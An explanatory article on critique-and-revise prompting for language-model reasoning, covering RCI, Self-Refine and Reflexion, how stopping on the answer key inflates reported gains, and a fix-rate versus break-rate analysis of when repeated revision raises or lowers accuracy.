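# Critique-and-revise prompting for multi-step reasoning: written and unwritten critique, and when to stop

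## What is critique-and-revise prompting?

In critique-and-revise prompting, a language model answers a question, looks for faults in its own answer, and then answers again, once or many times, until some rule ends the process. No training takes place, and each step passes information to the next only as text. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) calls its version Recursive Criticism and Improvement, or RCI. Two similar methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, appeared in the same month, March 2023.

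The method works on any kind of text, from program code to dialogue. Its appeal is clearest in multi-step reasoning, where the answer depends on a chain of intermediate results, as in an arithmetic word problem or a plan for restacking blocks.

### Direct answering and chains of thought

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to continue. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, call a prompt "few-shot" if it includes a few worked examples of the task and "zero-shot" if it has only the question and perhaps an instruction. With either kind of prompt, the simplest approach is direct answering, which means accepting the model's first answer without revising it.

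A first answer can still include a lot of working. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed a model one solved problem about tennis balls, then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved example gave only its final number. When the example included the arithmetic, the model wrote out its own steps (23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9) and got the right answer. This intermediate text is called a "chain of thought". Kojima and colleagues then found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one 2022 model's score on a set of school maths problems from 10.4% to 40.7%.

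The order of the text matters. Wei and colleagues tried asking for the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning to test whether extra computation alone would help, and it didn't. The reasoning steps seem to help because the model bases each new piece of text on the text already there.

Because of that dependence, an error in one step can carry through to the rest. If step two gives a wrong number, step three can do its arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong result. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. An eight-step solution then comes out right with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Real errors are not independent, and a faulty chain occasionally reaches the right answer by luck (Wei and colleagues found two such cases among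 50 correct answers), but it is clear enough that more steps make a wrong answer more likely. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to models having "no mechanism to correct their own errors" as they generate a solution. That was a fair description in 2021, but developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often with checks and corrections.

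Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from one model and judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or a single missing step. The other 54% showed a serious misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Critique seems better suited to the almost correct solutions, since a model that misread the question once may well misread it again.

### The loop

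Stripped down, a critique-and-revise loop looks like this:

```
answer = model(question)
for round = 1 to cap:
    critique = model(question, answer, "find problems with this answer")
    answer   = model(question, answer, critique, "improve the answer")
    if stop(answer, critique, round): break
return answer
```

A round is one pass through the indented lines. The same model usually performs every step. `cap` is the iteration cap, a fixed maximum number of rounds, and `stop` is any other rule that ends the loop. With a written critique, *T* rounds take 1 + 2*T* model calls, compared with one for direct answering without extra samples.

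Published loops vary in the details, and some of the details have consequences. In the pseudocode above, every first answer goes through at least one revision, including the answers that were right to begin with. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, put the test between the critique and the revision, so that a critique that finds nothing wrong can leave the answer alone. They also keep the whole history in the prompt. If $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the answer after $t$ revisions, $fb_t$ the critique of that answer and $\|$ the joining of one text to another, their revision step is

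$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $p_{\text{refine}}$ the instruction to revise. The hope is that a model with its earlier mistakes in view will avoid repeating them; the price is a prompt that grows every round. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a leaner form of the same loop, in which the revision step receives only the latest answer and the latest critique.

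Methods also differ in how much of the old answer they keep. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) still uses Self-Refine as a baseline, with up to ten rounds. In that set-up, the model writes the whole solution again each round, while the competing method keeps the opening steps that have passed a check and redoes only what follows.

### A worked example

Kim and colleagues illustrate RCI with a problem about a family's pay. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, which is half what her brother earns. Their mother earns twice the siblings' combined salary. How much do the three have together?

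The model's first answer correctly puts the brother at $10,000, the siblings together at $15,000 and the mother at $30,000, but then gives $30,000 as the family's total. The first of the two RCI prompts is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model replies that the sum should include Valerie, her brother and their mother. The second prompt is "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." The model then adds $5,000, $10,000 and $30,000 to get the correct total of $45,000.

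Neither prompt mentions money, salaries or sums, so both would work unchanged on a geometry problem. The critique is fairly loose. It describes what a correct total would include but doesn't identify the line that went wrong. The paper explains that the first answer counted only Valerie and her brother, but their salaries add up to $15,000, and the $30,000 is the mother's salary alone. The critique was still enough to correct the answer. In the same illustration, chain-of-thought prompting ends at $30,000 both with and without worked examples, so writing out the steps did not by itself prevent the error.

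The loop also needs a way to keep the model from changing a correct answer, which this one hand-picked example doesn't show. The first prompt is worded as if there are problems to find, and the model would have received the same prompt if Valerie's total had been right the first time.

### Two choices

Anyone who builds such a loop must decide whether the model writes its critique as a separate text (an explicit critique) or produces the new answer directly from the old one (an implicit revision). They must also decide what ends the loop.

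On the second, Kim and colleagues list three kinds of stopping condition: feedback from the environment, a preset maximum number of iterations, and "certain heuristics". The environment is whatever the model is acting on, such as a web page or a program interpreter. When their system operates a web page, for instance, it can keep revising an action until the software can carry it out. For reasoning problems, they set the maximum at two rounds. They don't specify the heuristics. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of one, although it ends a single attempt at a task rather than the whole loop. The attempt ends when the model has repeated the same action with the same result for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions.

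A cap needs no opinion about the answer. Most other rules do, and then it matters a great deal where the opinion comes from.

The critique can come from the model itself. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model has only its own judgement of whether the answer is correct. In the Valerie problem, the model would reread its answer of $30,000 and decide unaided whether to keep it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, names circularity as the main difficulty here, because the critic may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer.

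It can come from outside feedback, such as a test result, an error message, the output of a checking program, or a person's comment. In Valerie's case, a spreadsheet that adds the three salaries would be enough. Such feedback avoids the circularity, but it is available only when something can check the work. The model also has to interpret it correctly, and Tayal and colleagues note that a model can receive an accurate error report and still misidentify the cause.

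Under answer-key stopping, the experimenter compares each answer with the known correct one and ends the loop as soon as they match. Papers often call the key an "oracle". Like other external feedback, the key comes from outside the model, but it deserves its own category because it is always correct, apart from benchmark errors, and because nobody who needs the answer has it. Continuing the loop also reveals that the last answer was wrong.

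### The problems researchers use

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring them.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school maths problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write them, and the Valerie problem belongs to this set.
- MATH is harder: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, fixed a strict format for the final answer so that a program could mark it.
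- CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge with 12,247 multiple-choice questions, five options each. A typical one from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, concerns where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup (at a waterfall).
- StrategyQA consists of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is the example in the title of Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, and to answer it one has to think of comparing dates.
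- BIG-Bench Extra Hard covers 23 kinds of reasoning, among them logic, humour and spatial puzzles. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, built it after leading models had passed 90% on its predecessor. One of its tasks is to find the first mistake in somebody else's worked solution, which is the critic's job in isolation.
- Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a single hand moves blocks one at a time from one arrangement to another, and may lift only a block with nothing on top of it. It is one of the domains in a test suite by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), *PlanBench*.

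Researchers can check a Blocksworld plan without a stored answer, whereas the other tasks are scored by matching one. A program called a validator runs through the plan's moves and checks whether they obey the rules and reach the goal. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4's plan took six moves where the reference solution took four, and it still counted as a success. So a critique-and-revise loop on Blocksworld can use outside feedback even when nobody knows a solution beforehand, which is not true of a commonsense question.

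### Three papers from March 2023

The idea of having a model criticise its own text is a little older than the three papers that made it popular. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models found faults in their own summaries to help human graders work faster, and an experiment in which models revised their replies to remove harmful content.

RCI began as a method for getting a language model to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The model drafts a plan, adapts each action to the current web page, and then converts the action into a form the software accepts, with a chance to revise at each stage. RCI introduced the distinction between explicit and implicit critique, and showed that prompts with no hint about the task could improve answers to reasoning problems. For Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues developed the critique further by giving the model examples of specific,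 actionable feedback, such as a remark that a piece of code is slow because it adds numbers one by one and should use the formula $n(n+1)/2$. They tried the loop on seven tasks, only one of which was mathematical reasoning, with at most four rounds. Reflexion added memory across attempts. An evaluator scores a complete attempt, the model turns that score into a short written lesson, and the next attempt starts over with the lesson in the prompt. Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three lessons at a time.

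The three also differed in how much outside help they used, though less than the papers might suggest. Kim and colleagues suggested that Reflexion might be harder to scale than RCI because it needs explicit feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. But in their own reasoning experiments, they used the correct answers to decide when RCI should stop.

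## Did the first loops beat direct answering?

The first critique-and-revise loops beat direct answering, often by a wide margin, when researchers used the answer key to tell when to stop. Without the key, the same prompts on the same models mostly lowered scores on reasoning problems. Researchers had published both results by the end of 2023, using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and the GPT-4 of that summer. Those models are long superseded, so the scores are only of historical interest, but using the answer key to decide when to stop can distort results with any model.

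### RCI's reasoning scores

Kim and colleagues tested RCI on eight datasets, six of arithmetic problems and two of commonsense questions. They ran gpt-3.5-turbo at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text instead of sampling.

With the answer key used to decide when to stop and a cap of two rounds, scores rose on all eight datasets. On GSM8K, the score rose from 77.95% with zero-shot prompting to 85.43% with RCI. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, it rose from 48.81%, slightly below chance, to 61.81%. RCI also seemed to combine well with chain-of-thought prompting. "Let's think step by step" scored 82.28% on GSM8K alone and 86.22% with RCI, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the two methods work better together than separately.

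These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 254, which suggests that Kim and colleagues sampled that many questions from each dataset. If so, the gain on GSM8K was 19 questions, and the gain on top of chain-of-thought prompting was 10. It would also explain why the paper's tables give slightly different zero-shot scores on GSM8K (77.95% and 78.35%), a difference of one question.

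An appendix to the final version of the paper has the scores without the answer key, and they are much lower. RCI gets 72.83% on GSM8K, about five points below zero-shot prompting, and 46.06% on CommonSenseQA, where zero-shot prompting gets 64.56%. Adding RCI to chain-of-thought prompting lowers the GSM8K score from 82.28% to 74.40%, so the apparent benefit of combining them also disappears.

Kim and colleagues write in the main text that RCI without the answer key matched zero-shot prompting on half of the datasets, but in the appendix it scored lower on seven of the eight. They may have counted the smaller losses as ties. Even so, the main text alone makes RCI without the key look better than the full results do.

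An earlier version of the paper reported that the CommonSenseQA score rose from 53.15% to 68.11% with the key, one of the largest gains in the set. Measured from the appendix's zero-shot score of 64.56%, the gain is less than four points.

### Why the key can only help

Suppose that a share $a_t$ of the answers is right after $t$ rounds. The key ends the loop for every one of those questions, so only the remaining $1 - a_t$ go into another round. A revision of a wrong answer either repairs it or leaves it wrong. If $r_t$ is the share that the round repairs, then

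$$a_{t+1} = a_t + (1 - a_t)\, r_t .$$

Since $r_t$ can't be negative, accuracy can't fall, however bad the critic is. A model that answered every critique with nonsense would keep its original score, and if the nonsense happened to be right once, its score would go up.

Under answer-key stopping, the model is asked to find problems only when its answer is wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model would change a correct answer to a wrong one, which is the only way the loop can do harm.

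The answer key also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. Kim and colleagues point out that RCI raised scores even on SingleEq and AddSub, two datasets of simple problems on which chain-of-thought prompting is not useful. In their tests, "Let's think step by step" lowered the AddSub score from 85.83% to 83.86%. But a chain-of-thought prompt can cause the model to miss a question it would otherwise have got right, and the answer key prevented such losses only for RCI.

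### A guesser with the key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the model's revisions on CommonSenseQA with blind guesses to work out how large a gain the answer key alone could produce.

Take a model whose first answers are right 75.8% of the time, which was GPT-3.5's score in their tests. For the 24.2% that the model got wrong, the key has ruled out one of the five options, so a random guess among the other four is right one time in four:

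$$75.8 + \frac{24.2}{4} = 81.85 .$$

That leaves 18.15% wrong, with three untried options each:

$$81.85 + \frac{18.15}{3} = 87.9 .$$

(The paper's general formula is off by one in the number of rounds, but the paper's results follow this calculation.) Two more guesses would exhaust the options and bring the score to 100%.

With the answer key and up to two rounds of critique and revision, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, less than two points better than the guesser. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, while the guesser would have reached 91.0%. So GPT-4, prompted to revise only when it was wrong, did worse than picking at random from the other options, probably because it often kept its first answer.

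The same reasoning makes a stronger case against RCI on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no. If the answer key marks one answer wrong, the other is right, so switching every answer marked wrong, without any reasoning, would give 100% accuracy. RCI had two attempts at each wrong answer and ended at 61.81%.

### What scores with the key do measure

Kim and colleagues were open about using the answer key. They cite earlier work that did the same and describe the correct label as another source of feedback. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent places, but the final version of the RCI paper discloses this use in both the main text and the appendix.

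Scores with the key are still useful because they measure whether a model can repair an answer that somebody already knows to be wrong. A programmer is in this position whenever a test fails. If the sample was 254 questions, RCI repaired 19 of 56 wrong answers on GSM8K, or about a third. These repairs must have come from the text that the loop added to the prompt. Blind guessing would rarely succeed, since the answer to a GSM8K problem could be almost any number, and asking the same question again at temperature 0 would give much the same answer.

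On StrategyQA, RCI repaired 33 of 130 wrong answers. The questions are yes/no, so flipping every wrong answer would have repaired all 130. How much credit a repair deserves therefore depends on how many other answers were available.

Huang and colleagues ran their own tests at temperature 1, where a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Some of the gains they measured with the answer key may therefore come from a second or third attempt that happened to be right, regardless of the critique. Separating the two effects would require a control in which the model makes fresh attempts without critique and stops when one matches the key.

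In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of this literature, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues object more strongly. They class the use of correct answers in both RCI and Reflexion as "unrealistic" and say that such experiments can't settle any of the questions researchers were asking about self-correction. That seems right for the question most readers probably had in mind, which is whether the loop helps someone who doesn't know the answer. But it is too strong for tasks where some other check can replace the correct answer. Huang and colleagues accept this for program code, which a developer can run against tests. They also allow that a person who knows an answer may still want to see the reasoning that leads to it.

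### The same loop without the key

Huang and colleagues then ran the loop both ways. For GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, they used RCI's prompts and added only instructions on answer format. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they used Reflexion's prompts. The model had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory, and only an exact match with the reference answer counted as correct.

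GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. To reduce the cost, the tests of GPT-4 used only 200 random questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA. Each model could revise its answers up to twice. Without the answer key, both rounds of revision always ran, so each question took five model calls.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
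|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose when the answer key was used to decide when to stop, but without the key all six were lower after two rounds than before. The prompts and models were the same in both conditions, so the stopping rule explains why GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the key and 41.8% without it.

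Some of the drops in the table are too small to be good evidence of harm. GPT-3.5 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, but when Huang and colleagues repeated direct answering nine times with an earlier release of the same model, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.91 points. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 lost a single question. GPT-4's two-point drop on CommonSenseQA was four questions out of 200. In these cases, the safer conclusion is that the four extra model calls didn't help.

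Two of the results are much harder to attribute to chance. One is GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, which also appears in a milder form in Kim and colleagues' appendix. The other is GPT-4's drop on GSM8K. It started with 191 correct answers out of 200, so the loop had only nine errors to fix, and it ended with 178 correct.

Huang and colleagues give one of the CommonSenseQA failures in full. The question asks what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. GPT-3.5 first chose "puncture wound", the correct answer. When told to find problems with this answer, it reasoned that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suspect that this kind of question is especially vulnerable to such failures. The wrong options are all somewhat related to the question, so a model told to find fault with its choice can always make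 a case for another one.

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than it corrected a mistake. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly worked out that 30 days would cost him $75. In its critique, it correctly noted that four yogurts last two days, at a cost of $2.50 a day, but it then multiplied $2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and changed the answer to $37.50.

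The loop sometimes worked. In a problem about gift bags for a party, GPT-3.5 had allowed twice for the guests who would not show up, and the critique led it to change its answer from $18 to the correct $24. But the model couldn't reliably tell this case from Terry's, where revision made a correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues say that preventing such changes is key to successful self-correction, and the answer key had been preventing them.

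They also offer a more general explanation. If the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be close to the best the model can give. A request to review that answer adds no new information about the problem, and the extra text may pull the model away from a good answer. This explanation fits the fencing case well, but it fits the gift bags less well because there the model found a real error by going over the same facts again.

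Evaluations should also compare a procedure that takes five calls with other ways of using five calls. Huang and colleagues made this sort of comparison for a related method, in which copies of a model debate each other, and found that a majority vote over the same number of independent answers did better.

### Was it the wording of the critique prompt?

"Find problems with your answer" is a leading instruction, so a more neutral one might have produced better results. Huang and colleagues tried two alternatives with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. One asked the model to determine whether its answer was correct and to find the problems only if it was wrong. The other asked it to verify the answer and explain.

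Two rounds with the original prompt lowered the score from 75.9% to 74.7%. The first alternative prompt gave 75.4% and the second 74.4%. The wording made hardly any difference, and none of the three prompts improved on the first answer. Testing them on CommonSenseQA would have been more informative, because the original prompt lowered the score most there and a neutral prompt would have had much more to recover.

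The model version may matter as much as the prompt. Kim and colleagues don't specify which version of gpt-3.5-turbo they used. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version because the previous one, given RCI's prompt, nearly always rated its first answer correct. A loop built on that earlier version would seldom have changed an answer.

Huang and colleagues concede that some prompt could probably raise the score on a given benchmark. They object that searching for it would use outside feedback, since a person has to compare the results of different prompts with known answers. The same effort could also go into improving the first prompt, which would require no extra model calls when the system is in use. The objection about feedback is fair as a point about what counts as intrinsic self-correction, but someone who wants a better system might not care where the prompt came from, as long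 as it also works on new questions.

### Self-Refine on mathematics

Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but scores on mathematical reasoning barely changed. GPT-3.5 scored 64.1% both before and after Self-Refine, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

This happened because the critic rarely objected. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. If that figure covers all its answers, the critic objected to at most 6% of them, although about 25% were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong answers.

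This also helps explain why Self-Refine did no harm on these problems, while RCI without the key did. Self-Refine can stop when a critique finds no errors, but RCI still prompts for an improved answer. A critic that approves nearly every answer therefore does no harm in Self-Refine, but it also helps very little.

Madaan and colleagues found that the gain on mathematics rises to five points or more if an outside source identifies when the model's current answer is wrong. That agrees with the RCI results. These models could correct some of their wrong answers, provided that something else identified them.

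### Weak first prompts

Self-Refine's larger gains came on tasks such as rewriting dialogue replies and making code more readable. Huang and colleagues examined another of these tasks, CommonGen-Hard, in which the model must write a coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, such as "vest", "snow" and "piano". The score is the percentage of the concepts that appear in the text. Madaan and colleagues had reported that Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%.

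The first prompt in that experiment consisted of ten examples, each a list of concepts followed by a sentence. It didn't state that the sentence had to include every concept, but the critique prompt implied this by asking which concepts were missing. So the loop helped at least partly by clarifying the task.

Huang and colleagues wrote a new first prompt that asked for a paragraph with "ALL" of the concepts. They say they wrote it casually and did not optimise it.

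| First prompt | Concepts covered, one call | After Self-Refine, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Explicit request for all concepts | 81.8% | 75.1% |

One call with a clear instruction beat seven calls with an unclear one. When Huang and colleagues added the Self-Refine loop to the clear instruction, the score fell. They also report that many outputs in that run failed, for instance because of their format, and that they had to regenerate them.

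The comparison is imperfect because the original prompt leads the model to write one sentence, while the new one asks for a paragraph, which can fit 30 concepts more easily. In the sample that Huang and colleagues print, the new prompt produced well over a hundred words, and the old prompt produced a single crowded sentence. Some of the jump from 53.0% to 81.8% may come from the extra room, and a score that counts only concepts doesn't show how much. The objection to the original experiment still holds, because a requirement known in advance belongs in the first prompt. If the loop supplies it later, the resulting gain comes from fixing an omission in that prompt.

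Kamoi and colleagues call an evaluation "unfair" when the loop starts from worse answers than the model could have given with the same information. After setting aside the unfair and unrealistic experiments, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They make an exception for tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the answer splits into parts that the model can check one by one.

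## When does a round of revision raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

When nothing outside the model protects its correct answers, a round of revision corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong. The change in accuracy is only the difference between the two, so a level score might mean that the round changed nothing, or that it corrected many answers and made equally many wrong.

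### Fixes against breaks

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before the round. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the round turns into right ones, and the break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Right answers after the round come from two places: the earlier right answers that survived, and the wrong ones that the model repaired. So the new accuracy is

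$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f ,$$

and subtracting $p$ gives the change:

$$p' - p = (1-p)f - pb .$$

The round helps only if $(1-p)f$ exceeds $pb$. Dividing both sides by $(1-p)b$ turns this into a condition on the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds exactly for any set of questions graded before and after the round. Answer-key stopping is the special case $b = 0$.

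Several papers use the same two quantities under different names. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, call $f$ the "critique score" and $1-b$ the "confidence level". Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, refers to correction and corruption rates. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use "error correction rate" and "error introduction rate".

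### Why a strong model has more to lose

The fix rate is a share of the wrong answers and the break rate is a share of the right ones, and a strong model has many more right answers than wrong ones. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so revision raises accuracy only if the fix rate is more than three times the break rate. At 95% accuracy, it has to be more than nineteen times the break rate.

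A round of revision that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 75% gains 7.5 points and loses 3.75, ending at 78.75%. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75, ending at 91.75%. Reitich points out that at 95%, a round that breaks more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

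GPT-4's drop on GSM8K without the key is close to this extreme. Huang and colleagues didn't report which answers changed, but Reitich shows that the first-round totals still put bounds on the break rate. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before the round and 183 after. The round could have fixed anything from none to all nine of the errors, so it must have broken between eight and 17 right answers. The break rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, while the fix rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

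*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) tracks a more recent model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, through one revision of its answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The model fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers, a fix rate of 27%, and broke 31 of its 1,220 right ones, a break rate of 2.5%. A wrong answer was more than ten times as likely to be fixed as a right answer was to be broken, but the number of right answers still fell to 1,216 because the model started with about twelve right answers for every wrong one. The difference between 27 and 31 is too small to establish that revision did real harm. About half of the model's first attempts also hit a length limit before they finished, so some of the fixes may only reflect a second chance to finish.

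### What repeated rounds do

Now suppose that $f$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round. Writing $p_t$ for the accuracy after $t$ rounds and collecting terms gives

$$p_{t+1} = f + (1-f-b)\,p_t .$$

Accuracy stops moving when $p_{t+1} = p_t$. Call that value $p^*$ and solve for it:

$$p^* = \frac{f}{f+b} .$$

Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to $p^*$ by $1-f-b$, so

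$$p_t = p^* + (1-f-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*) .$$

This is Yang and colleagues' formula with different symbols. As long as $f + b$ is below 1, accuracy approaches $p^*$ steadily, from below or from above, and the starting accuracy doesn't change this limit. A round raises accuracy exactly when $(1-p)f > pb$, which rearranges to $p < f/(f+b)$, meaning that accuracy is below the limit.

If the rates $f$ and $b$ stay constant, each round's change in accuracy is $1-f-b$ times the previous round's change. So if the first round helps, every later round helps a little less, and if the first round hurts, all the others do too. The best number of rounds is then either zero or as many as the user is willing to pay for. A score that rises for two rounds and then falls is evidence that the rates have changed.

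### Two cases from 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help*, ran one round of revision on several tasks and published the shares of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Two of their results lie near opposite ends of the range the formula allows: Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and DeepSeek V3.1 on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical expression true.

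| | Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | DeepSeek V3.1, satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 35.0% | 78.6% |
| Fixed, as a share of all questions | 12.75% | 14.5% |
| Broken, as a share of all questions | 13.25% | 0.4% |
| Fix rate $f$ | 12.75 / 65.0 ≈ 0.20 | 14.5 / 21.4 ≈ 0.68 |
| Break rate $b$ | 13.25 / 35.0 ≈ 0.38 | 0.4 / 78.6 ≈ 0.005 |
| Right after one round | 34.5% | 92.7% |
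| Limit $f/(f+b)$ | about 34% | about 99% |

Revision changed 26% of Haiku's answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but its score fell by only half a point. The model started almost exactly at its limit, so more rounds at these rates would keep changing answers without improving the total.

Revision can also leave a score unchanged because it neither fixes nor breaks any answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, this happened with OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that had 533 GSM8K answers right both before and after. Its checking step marked most of the answers to keep, and the software kept nearly all the rest by default. The scores alone don't distinguish this case from Haiku's, but Haiku's loop needs a way to protect right answers, while OLMo's needs a critic that raises some objections.

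For DeepSeek, the formula predicts about 97% accuracy after a second round and 98.6% after a third. Stav and colleagues ran only one round, so these are extrapolations, and the estimated limit depends on very few breaks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 234 formulas, of which 34 were repaired and one was broken. One break in 184 right answers is compatible with a true break rate of up to about 3%, which would put the limit near 96%, still far above the model's starting accuracy.

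The two columns also differ in procedure, since Haiku wrote out a critique before revising, while DeepSeek revised its satisfiability answers directly. But the break rate seems to matter more than anything else in the table. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered the same multiple-choice questions as Haiku and wrote the same kind of critique. Its fix rate was 25%, not much above Haiku's 20%, but its break rate was 3.5%, against Haiku's 38%. Its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. With Haiku's fix and break rates, its accuracy would have fallen by almost 29 points.

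### Do the rates stay constant?

The fix rate is likely to fall over successive rounds because the errors that revision can repair become a smaller share of those left. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers are slips that a round repairs 60% of the time, and the other 50 are misunderstandings that it never repairs. Ignoring breaks, the first round fixes 30 of the 100 answers, the second fixes 12 of the remaining 70 (17%), and the third fixes about five of the remaining 58 (8%). Someone who assumed the first round's 30% rate would last would expect about 66 repairs after three rounds. The actual total is about 47, and further rounds can't raise it above 50.

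Right answers also vary in how easily revision breaks them. The least stable ones break first, which lowers the break rate in later rounds, so a prediction from one round can be too high or too low. Breaks also return easy questions to the pool of wrong answers, and because a later round may fix them, the fix rate falls more slowly.

Evidence from program repair also suggests that errors differ a lot. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) studied repeated repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks, and reports that whether a failing program gets fixed depends overwhelmingly on the task.

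Yang and colleagues put only the latest answer into the revision prompt, so the prompt doesn't show how many rounds came before. For a single question, they therefore treat the chance of correcting a wrong answer, or of spoiling a right one, as the same in every round. This argument wouldn't cover Self-Refine, which keeps its whole history in the prompt. For a whole dataset, the two rates are averages over questions, weighted by how likely the current answer to each question is to be wrong or right. These weights shift as answers change, so the averages can drift even if the rates for each question stay constant. Yang and colleagues therefore have to assume that the averages are constant, and they check this on one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, where both rates stayed nearly level over several rounds.

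The rates depend on the prompt and the method of revision as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell round after round towards a lower limit, whereas asking the question again had raised it. *AMTFV* (2026), which presents a way of checking mathematical solutions with software tools, reports a fix rate of 18.4% and a break rate of 2.8%. Two versions of an earlier method, ProgCo, had fix rates of 9.4% and 12.2% and break rates of 3.7% and 4.2%. By the formula, revision at AMTFV's rates would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 87%, while the thresholds for the two versions of ProgCo are about 72% and 74%.

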